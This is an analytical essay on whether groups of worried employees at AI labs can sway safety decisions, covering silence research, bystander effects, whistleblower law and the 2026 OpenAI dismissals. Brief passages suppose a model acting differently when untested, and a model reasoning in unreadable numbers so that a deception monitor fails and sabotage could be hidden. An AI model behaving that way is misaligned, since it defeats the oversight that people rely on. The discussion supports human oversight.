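Such averages are weak evidence of cause, since well-run companies may find it easier to attract the women directors they want. They could also miss a threshold, because most of the boards studied had less than 10% women, so few would have reached a critical mass if one existed. Norway's 40% quota is closer to an experiment, because a law forced the change. Studies of it found that profits and company value fell, but the companies had also appointed younger and less experienced directors, so the number of women wasn't the only thing that changed.

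### Three worried people in a meeting of ten

Suppose three like-minded people in a room are enough. How often a meeting includes three worried employees depends on how common the concern is. The table gives the chances for a meeting of ten, again assuming that attendees are chosen at random from all staff.

| Share of staff with the concern | At least one present | At least two present | At least three present |
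|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 25% | 94% | 76% | 47% |

When the share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance of having at least one such person in the room a little more than doubles, while the chance of having at least three rises about fortyfold. At 10%, most meetings would have enough such people if one is sufficient, but hardly any would if it takes three.

Even if influence jumps when a meeting gains a third worried person, the company as a whole doesn't change abruptly when the share of worried staff passes 25%. The proportion of meetings with at least three such people rises smoothly as that share grows. In a meeting of 10, the chance of having at least three reaches one half when about 26% of staff share the concern. This is close to Centola's 25% only by coincidence, since in a meeting of 20 the chance reaches one half at about 13%.

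The results change a good deal if people are not assigned to meetings at random. Suppose the worried 5% make up the whole of a few teams, and each meeting consists of ten people from one team. Then 5% of meetings are full of worried people and the others have none. The chance of having at least one in the room falls from 40% to 5%, while the chance of having at least three rises from 1% to 5%. Clustering therefore helps if dissent needs three people to be effective, but hurts if one is enough.

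Executives may also favour people who have launched products smoothly. If, as a result, only 1% of the people they might invite share the concern, the chance that a meeting includes at least one person who does is about 10%.

A reserved seat has the opposite effect. If the head of safety always attends and shares the concern, at least one concerned person is certain to be present. If a lottery fills the other nine seats, the chance of having at least three also rises from 1% to 7%. Doubling the number of concerned employees across the company would raise that chance no further, and would raise the chance of having at least one by far less.

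### What carries over to a lab

No player in Centola's naming game could choose a name for the whole group, but a chief executive can release a model even if most of the staff object, unless he needs them to stay. A great deal of revenue may also depend on the launch, whereas the players lost nothing by switching to a new name for a face once their partners used it.

The experiments probably apply more to a lab's habits than to its decisions about releases. These habits include listing known failures in launch documents and asking a colleague what the tests missed. Engineers pick them up largely by copying each other, and no executive has to approve each case, so a committed quarter of a team could plausibly change them.

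Dissenters would have to be as persistent as the confederates, who repeated their name round after round whatever anyone else did. Signing an open letter takes a few seconds, so signatures from a quarter of the staff do not show that a quarter of them are that persistent. The confederates also met everyone else in their group equally often, while safety researchers may spend most of the week with each other.

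Boards are more like labs because money is at stake, but directors can vote and can replace the chief executive. A tester who comes to a meeting to present one slide can do neither. The women in these studies also weren't united by a shared objection, and Kramer's interviewees thought it helped that the women disagreed with one another. Three testers who make the same argument in the same words might benefit less from their number. Two allies would probably make it easier for a dissenter to get a proper discussion, but none of these studies found a share of staff at which executives change a decision.

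The idea from Andreoni and colleagues that best carries over to AI labs is that the threshold depends on the penalty for standing out. By their formula, halving the penalty in the baseline groups would have lowered the threshold from 43% to 36%, even if no more people preferred green. In a lab, managers set much of that penalty through whom they promote and how they react to bad news.

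## Whether people with concerns speak up, and whether numbers help

Most people have kept quiet about a problem at work at least once, so fewer employees raise a safety concern than have one. Having more colleagues who share the concern doesn't always close that gap. They can make speaking up less frightening, but they can also make it seem unnecessary, since any of them could do it instead.

### Is it safe, and will it do any good?

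For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking part-time business courses. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up at work.

The 85% is the share of people who had kept quiet about at least one concern, not the share of concerns that went unraised. If employees each had 18 concerns and a 90% chance of raising each one, about 85% of them would still have kept quiet at least once (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85). The interviewees also volunteered knowing the study was about speaking to superiors, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part.

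Two of the same researchers, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, had argued in 2000 that silence in organisations rests on the shared beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. Many workplaces seem to encourage these beliefs. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

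The two judgements fit together in a simple rule. An employee speaks up when

p · B > C,

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is how much the change matters to her, and C is what she expects speaking to cost her. If a tester values a delayed release at 100 and puts the cost of asking for one at 5, she will ask as long as she sees more than a 5% chance of success. A manager who promises that nobody will suffer for speaking lowers C, but this achieves nothing if he has ignored every objection so far and she believes p is zero. Milliken and colleagues also compare the decision to a calculation of this kind, but warn that frightened people remember bad outcomes more easily and so tend to exaggerate the danger.

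The consequences people feared were mostly social. In the interviews, 30% mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker" and 27.5% the fear of damaging a relationship they relied on, while 22.5% mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile. A label can do lasting damage if colleagues stop sharing information with the "troublemaker", because she then does her job less well and her next warning is easier to dismiss. A rule against firing dissenters would not prevent these social consequences. One insider at an AI company similarly expected a formal report to lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than being fired.

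Low rank makes both judgements worse. About a third of the interviewees mentioned their own inexperience or junior position as a reason for silence. Morrison and two co-authors later studied feelings of powerlessness in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and found that they played a key part in keeping people quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. An employee who knows that the head of safety can stop a release has more reason to take a problem to him, so his veto may lead employees to voice more concerns, as well as leading executives to act on more of them.

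Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, calls the belief that one can safely take such risks with one's colleagues "psychological safety". She treats it as a belief that a team shares, and found that teams with more of it were readier to ask for help and discuss mistakes. If that is right, psychological safety may vary from team to team in a lab with 250 teams. A chief executive who sincerely welcomes bad news could employ a team leader who punishes it, and a tester usually deals with the team leader.

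Some people keep quiet even under a boss who has never punished anyone. Edmondson and James Detert found that employees carry unspoken rules about superiors from one job to the next, such as not going over the boss's head, not embarrassing the boss in public, and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The last rule is harmful in AI safety, because a researcher may have good reason to suspect that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it long before she can prove it or knows what to do about it.

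Employees also learn to stay silent from what happens to their colleagues. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees described watching bosses humiliate a colleague or hearing that someone else's complaint had changed nothing. Morrison and Milliken suggested that employees can apply such lessons from one subject to others. An engineer who sees a colleague snubbed for raising a computer security concern may say nothing about a failed safety test.

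### The voice bystander effect

Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up", one of them recalled. This shared knowledge may have been one of the reasons nobody spoke, although people who think dissent needs critical mass would see a group large enough to be heard if its members acted together.

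*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found in three studies that people were less willing to take an issue to those above them when they thought their peers knew about it too (summarized in Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The name comes from research on emergencies, in which people are often slower to help a stranger when others are present because each feels less responsible. The first study surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. The second was a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates working in a hierarchy, and in the third, 440 working adults responded to a written scenario.

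The result held after the researchers adjusted for whether people thought speaking up was safe and whether they thought it would make a difference. So people also seem to make a third judgement, about whose job it is to speak up. The tester may be confident that her director would thank her for a warning and act on it, but still not send one because six other people have seen the same test result.

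This finding is the most awkward one for the critical-mass view, which predicts that people become bolder as more of their colleagues share a concern. However, it describes what each individual does, and a company needs only one of them to speak. If a single person who knows about a flaw has a 40% chance of reporting it, ten people acting independently are just as likely to produce at least one report if each has a 5% chance. The bystander effect could make each of them one-seventh as likely to speak, and management would still be more likely to hear about the flaw than if only one person knew.

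Whether the drop could be steep enough to outweigh the extra people depends on how they reason. Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n people know about a flaw and one report is enough to get it fixed. Reporting costs C to whoever does it, and each of them suffers a loss of B if nobody does. Everyone would rather report than let the flaw through, but would most like a colleague to report it. If they reason alike and can't coordinate, each will report with some probability q that makes speaking and silence equally attractive:

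C = B · (1 − q)^(n − 1).

The chance that nobody reports is then

(1 − q)^n = (C/B)^(n/(n − 1)).

The table shows what happens when reporting costs half as much as the loss.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, each additional person who knows makes a report less likely, and the first few lower the likelihood most. The model leaves out the comfort of having others on one's side, but it can show how much comfort people would need. For ten people to be as likely as two to produce a report, having eight more colleagues who know would have to reduce the burden of speaking up from 50% of the loss to about 29%. That is a large reduction, but it is possible if the main burden is looking like the only person who worries.

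Real employees don't calculate like this, and a lone one often stays silent however serious the flaw. But the model does fit situations where one report would be enough and nobody can tell whether anyone has made it. This is often the case in a lab before a release meeting, such as when seven people have seen that the filter fails but the executives haven't.

Once the executives know about the failure and still plan to release the model, they learn nothing new from another report. After that, the number of people prepared to disagree with the plan matters. Hussain and colleagues studied duplicated information, so their findings are much less relevant here, where nobody can assume that a colleague's objection makes her own redundant.

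The influence of other people also depends on whether they have spoken up or merely know about the problem. Asch's subjects gained courage from a partner who had already contradicted the majority aloud, while Hussain's participants had only peers who could have said something. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, which combined an experiment with repeated short surveys of employees, found that people who saw a coworker speak up felt more inspired and then spoke up more themselves. Colleagues who share a concern therefore probably discourage others from speaking if they stay silent but encourage them if they speak up, which would explain how both findings can be true. This also helps explain why a good organiser can matter so much, because collecting names gets people who already know about a problem to speak up visibly.

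Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's peers generally get on well with their managers, because she can then easily imagine a peer passing the message on. A lab where researchers chat with executives over lunch may therefore be more prone to it than a strictly hierarchical one. In a lab where only one tester speaks to the head of safety, that tester knows the message won't get through unless she passes it on.

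An anonymous poll could lead some employees to speak up and others to stay quiet. In Andreoni's experiment, a poll helped most groups abandon a choice that nobody wanted any more, but each player had to switch for the group to change. If a lab announces that 60% of its staff are worried about a release, some of them will feel less alone and speak up. Others will stay quiet because they think the executives now know, although executives can't learn from a percentage how to get past the filter. Even if no more employees became worried, the lab could avoid this by asking a named person to write up the technical objections, or by requiring each tester to record whether she would release the model.

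### Colleagues who repeat a concern

The bystander effect concerns the first person to raise a problem, but the second person to speak up can matter almost as much, because managers often pass over what a junior colleague says. Bain, Kreps and colleagues (2021) studied amplification, in which someone publicly endorses a colleague's contribution and gives her credit for it. In a meeting about the browser agent, for example, a product manager might say that the team should answer the safety researcher's point about hidden instructions before moving on.

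Amplification raised the status of both the person who spoke up and the person who amplified them in two experiments and a field study (with more than 2,760 participants in total, according to a summary by Bain and colleagues). It helped people who pointed out problems as much as people who suggested improvements, which matters for safety dissenters because they mostly point out problems. The University of Notre Dame reported that people also rated the same ideas as better when someone had amplified them.

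This is more practical than it might sound because the amplifier benefits too. Someone who would never raise an objection first may be happy to second one if it makes her look good, so not every worried person on a team has to be brave enough to go first. The amplifier doesn't have to share the concern, either. A product manager who thinks the agent is probably safe can still insist that the team answer the researcher, so there are many more possible allies than people who would sign a letter.

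But people in an experiment can rate an idea highly and grant status to the person who raised it without having to act on the idea or lose revenue. Giving credit can also backfire when the boss is hostile, because he then knows whom to blame. In that case a colleague might do better to present the argument as her own, though the researcher would then lose recognition that could make people listen to her next time.

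Satterstrom and colleagues offer better evidence that coworkers can affect decisions. They followed a healthcare team whose members revived ideas that had seemed to fail. This is closer to the view that a few persistent people are enough, although here several people persisted in turn, rather than one determined dissenter.

Such persistence is hard to maintain. Satterstrom and colleagues point out that frontline healthcare workers whose ideas go nowhere are more likely to burn out and less likely to join later efforts at change. A lab that ignores one concern may therefore miss later warnings too, because its staff come to expect less from speaking up.

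### What lab staff have told researchers

All of these studies took place outside frontier labs. No representative survey of lab staff about raising safety concerns appears to exist, so nobody can say what share of worried employees at OpenAI or Anthropic have told their managers.

The best-known early evidence came from interviews by Gladstone AI, which the US State Department commissioned to assess the national security risks of advanced AI. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that the company interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee described a "lax approach to safety" that came from a reluctance to slow down. Another doubted that their lab could contain the very advanced AI it expected to build soon. Technical staff at many labs privately thought their company's security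 too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing its models.

Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of these people were weighing whether to go public and expected to lose influence over later decisions if they did. That is a sensible reason not to go public, but it doesn't show whether they had spoken up at work. Some may have confided in Gladstone because their managers had ignored them, and others because they had never dared to tell their managers. The 200 experts were also not all lab employees, and people who agree to discuss AI dangers with a government contractor are probably more worried than their colleagues.

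*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a more recent survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in the company, which are more serious consequences than the labels that worried Milliken's interviewees.

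The 82% figure is weak evidence about safety concerns in AI labs. It covers AI workers in general and mixes safety with accuracy, so a developer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as one who hid a dangerous test result. It is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among employees in finance, consulting and other businesses two decades earlier, so even if it is accurate, it gives no reason to think that silence is more common in AI than elsewhere, though the stakes may be higher.

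Other evidence shows that concern is widespread, but not who has voiced it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But many AI researchers don't work at frontier labs, and it is much easier to express concern in a survey than to raise it with a vice president.

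Several lab employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. There are at least two ways this could have happened even though so many employees were worried. The executives may have heard the concerns and weighed them differently, or many employees may have left it to somebody else to speak up. The second is quite possible, because the leaders had publicly described the same dangers. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. After reading that, a junior engineer could easily conclude that her own warning would add nothing, even if she knew about a specific fault that he did not.

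AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, reviewed six cases of named public whistleblowers and found that they had first raised their concerns internally. One was Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft never withdrew the product but later updated some of its safety features. AIWI found some change at the company in all six cases. But these people persisted until their concerns drew outside attention, so we can't learn much from them about how often an ordinary warning succeeds, or anything about people who kept quiet.

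AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It asks about barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. The survey is anonymous and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This may reassure frightened employees, but it makes respondents hard to verify, so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Because participation is voluntary, the results could overstate how often staff stay silent if aggrieved staff are the most likely to reply, or understate it if the most frightened don't trust that the survey is anonymous.

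A random sample would solve part of that problem, but only the labs have the staff lists needed to draw one. Almost anywhere, more than 80% of people will say yes if asked whether they have ever kept quiet. It would be more useful to ask about the respondent's most recent safety concern, whether she raised it and with whom, how many colleagues knew about it, and whether any of them had already spoken. With enough answers, researchers could compare concerns that one person knew about with those that ten did, and find out whether the bystander effect or the comfort of allies is stronger inside a lab.

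## Secrecy, dismissal and legal protection

How many employees are willing to speak depends partly on what they risk. At a frontier lab, they could lose their jobs or shares, or be sued over confidential information. A small increase in that risk can have a large effect. In the version of Granovetter's model where 100 employees had thresholds from 0 to 99, all of them signed the letter. Suppose a stern company reminder about leaks makes each employee want one more name on the letter before adding her own. The thresholds now run from 1 to 100, so nobody will sign first and the letter gets no signatures, even though all 100 are as worried about the release as before.

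Secrecy also keeps people from learning how many colleagues agree with them. Labs restrict what staff can see of unreleased models for good reasons, such as to prevent theft and protect their competitive position. But an engineer who sees an alarming test result may not be allowed to show it to the colleague most likely to share her alarm. If five teams each have one such engineer, each of the five may think she is the only one who is worried.

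### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Its exit documents allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

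After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

The agreements also affected people who still worked there. If ten researchers leave over safety and nine sign, their former colleagues hear from one critic and see nine people who seem to have left happy. A worried employee would underestimate how many people had shared her concern, and couldn't correct the error by asking the nine who signed.

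On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn" (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, according to *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The six included all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

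An OpenAI employee who read the letter could therefore see that a few current colleagues agreed with it, but not who they were. She couldn't ask them what they knew, or judge whether they were people she respected. Anonymous signatures protect the people who sign, but encourage the next person less than named ones do. Platformer also noted that the group gave few details. One would expect that from people under confidentiality agreements, but it made their warning hard to assess.

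The signatories asked the companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering risks, create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

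### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

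All three had recently posted about safety on X. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Responding to the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, Wang warned about the race towards self-improving AI. On 11 September, less than three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

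OpenAI said its investigation found that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

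Press reports differ slightly on whom the researchers allegedly talked to. The Journal first reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which early coverage did not identify (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face attack or to METR, which many readers will have assumed was the organisation involved. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was at least part of the complaint.

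Later reports pointed to a different organisation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs. It was also worried about spying after the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

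The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use that inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni described working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow how a model reasons and notice if it is planning something harmful.

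In their 8 October open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni added that Balesni had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. They also denied leaking material for an article about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models, which they said had undermined their work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that nobody at the company had raised it with them.

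On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

### Enforcing confidentiality or warning dissenters

OpenAI may have been enforcing confidentiality rules that it would have applied to anyone. A lab has to protect its model designs, and even a well-meaning researcher can put them at risk by discussing them on a private phone. Or OpenAI may have used those rules to get rid of critics and warn the rest, as Balesni believes. Both explanations could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical.

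The timing is only weak evidence that the three were dismissed for their criticism, though it looks suspicious. If half of OpenAI's safety staff had posted similar warnings in September, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three people dismissed for unrelated reasons were all critics. Also, the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack knew the most sensitive details and had particular reason to be alarmed, so they were more likely than most both to criticise the company and to have secrets they could mishandle.

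The disappearing messages are also ambiguous evidence. Suppose 90% of people who leak secrets would use them, but so would 60% of safety researchers with nothing to hide. Finding them would then multiply the odds that a researcher had leaked by only 1.5. Disappearing messages also destroy the best evidence of what she shared, including evidence that might clear her.

OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be better evidence. Its account would be stronger if it had fired an engineer with no record of criticism for similar chats, and the researchers' account would be stronger if product staff routinely discussed unreleased models with outside partners over Signal and kept their jobs. The written rules in force at the time also matter. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies as the Hugging Face investigation went on, so it may have judged some of their conduct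 by rules that were not yet clear.

It would also help to know when the investigation of the researchers began. If it started as an inquiry into the leak about model designs, it could easily have led to their phones without anyone caring what they had posted. It would be much harder to explain as routine enforcement if it began after an executive complained about their posts.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. The main reason it gave was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. He says the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. Together, the cases could show that OpenAI has for years either been strict about confidentiality or used it against critics.

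The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the motive. Someone deciding whether to send a worrying result to METR knows only that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, apparently over contacts with outsiders. If she can't tell which contacts are allowed, she will probably be very cautious, and may avoid conversations that the company would have permitted. Korbak and colleagues reported that people they used to work with had become "afraid to speak", but they are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of staff.

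OpenAI could limit this effect without reinstating anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and that the internal memo expressed agreement with their recommendations. Publishing a list of permitted contacts would do the company little harm if its only aim was to protect its designs.

### What the law protects

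California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law aimed most directly at employees of frontier labs. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, does not appear to have become law by December 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

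| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
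| To whom | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and legal fees for those who win | Compensation and temporary court protection, under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

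California and the EU also make it easier to prove retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. A lawsuit under these rules could reveal much of the evidence missing in the OpenAI case.

METR and Redwood Research are not on California's list of recipients. SB 53 would not protect a researcher who found a catastrophic danger and described it to Greenblatt on Signal, though it might protect her for telling her own managers. The EU rules allow disclosure to the public when, for instance, there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. They offer little protection to someone who consults an outside expert because she isn't yet sure there is a problem, which may be when an AI safety researcher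 most needs advice.

Legal protection also depends on where an employee works. A researcher in Paris can rely on the EU rules. A researcher in San Francisco can send the same report to the European Commission, but if she is fired for it, she probably can't use European law to get her job back.

A practice can be dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose a lab trains its next model to reason in strings of numbers instead of words because it's cheaper. Software that scanned the model's reasoning for signs of deception stops working. An engineer whose job is to cut computing costs notices and worries that the model could hide sabotage. No law requires a model's reasoning to be readable, and the lab's safety framework doesn't mention it.

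SB 53 does not cover her, because managing risk isn't her job. California's older whistleblower law covers ordinary employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations, and she hasn't seen one. If she moved to the safety team, SB 53 would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the practice posed a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She can explain how an unreadable model might cause harm, but she can't say what the incident would be, and a court could decide either way.

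Her position would be stronger if the lab had promised in its published framework to monitor the model's reasoning. Breaking that promise could violate SB 53, and she could report the violation without having to predict a disaster. This legal risk also gives labs a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

If the engineer worked in the lab's Paris office, she could argue that the company had breached its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce the serious risks of its most capable models. Reasonable grounds for believing this would protect her even if she later turned out to be wrong. The lab might reply that the duty doesn't extend to how a model reasons. The proposed US act would cover her whatever her job, even if no one had broken a law, but she would have to identify a "substantial and specific" danger.

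All three sets of rules protect someone who makes a report. They give much less protection to someone who asks colleagues whether they are worried too, though a critical mass usually begins with such conversations. US federal labour law protects many employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but a danger to the public may not count as a working condition. Legal protection may therefore do more to help a well-informed tester report a danger alone than to help her organise 50 colleagues.

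### Reporting channels inside the labs

OpenAI has published a policy for raising concerns and runs an anonymous hotline. Google's code of conduct lets staff report through managers or a helpline, but Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework has no separate channel for safety dissent. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the report was about the officer's conduct. Anthropic also promised in the policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that a clause existed, which ruled out the kind of secret agreement OpenAI had used.

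SB 53 adds some minimum requirements for the largest developers. They must send regular summaries to officers and directors, and give anyone who reports a concern a monthly update on what they are doing about it. They don't have to send a report to a director it accuses of wrongdoing. The monthly updates should make it harder for a company to leave a concern unanswered, although it could keep replying "still under review" for a long time.

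Confidential channels protect people, but they can also hide agreement. If 14 employees separately report the same flaw, each knows only about her own report. Publishing the number of reports on each subject would show all 14 that others share their concern without exposing any of them. A lab could also let staff lodge a concern that stays sealed until, say, ten others have lodged the same one. Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault, uses a similar system to match people who name the same attacker. But an urgent warning shouldn't have to wait for ten more people. The voice bystander effect also suggests that some employees who saw a high published count would leave the reporting to others.

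An internal warning can also reach the right people and still fail. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives refused to act, replying that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This gives some support to the two employees' view that better monitoring was worth a delay.

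Evidence from other industries suggests that companies benefit when staff use internal reporting channels. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for many American businesses. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits afterwards and pay less in fines and settlements. Managers should therefore not take many reports as a sign of unusually many problems, or an absence of reports as a sign that all is well.

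The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because companies that encourage reports may also be better run in other ways. The sample also left out companies that didn't use the provider's hotlines. The reports covered ordinary matters such as harassment and accounting, which an investigator can often check against a known rule. A warning that a model may deceive its users in a year is harder to investigate. It may also describe something lawful, in which case ignoring it might not lead to a fine or lawsuit until after an accident. A lab could therefore do well on the outcomes that Stubben and Welch measured while dismissing its most serious warnings.

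## What happened when many employees acted together

A company can dismiss three researchers far more easily than 4,000, so employees who protest in large groups have some protection even where the law gives them none. If the critical-mass view is right, large groups should also get what they ask for more often than small ones. Staff at AI companies have protested in large numbers often enough to test this roughly, although many objected to military contracts or their company's politics rather than to a dangerous model.

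### Two protests at Google

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The petitioners were roughly 5% of the 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Several employees resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year, and then published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

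Fortune (2026) described the protest as eventually forcing Google to abandon the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, wrote only that the protest contributed. That claim is easier to defend because Google lost so little money by giving way. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, less than 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue that year, though some managers hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the protest changed what Google did but not what the Pentagon got. In 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles.

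The second protest began in December 2020 over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying. Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

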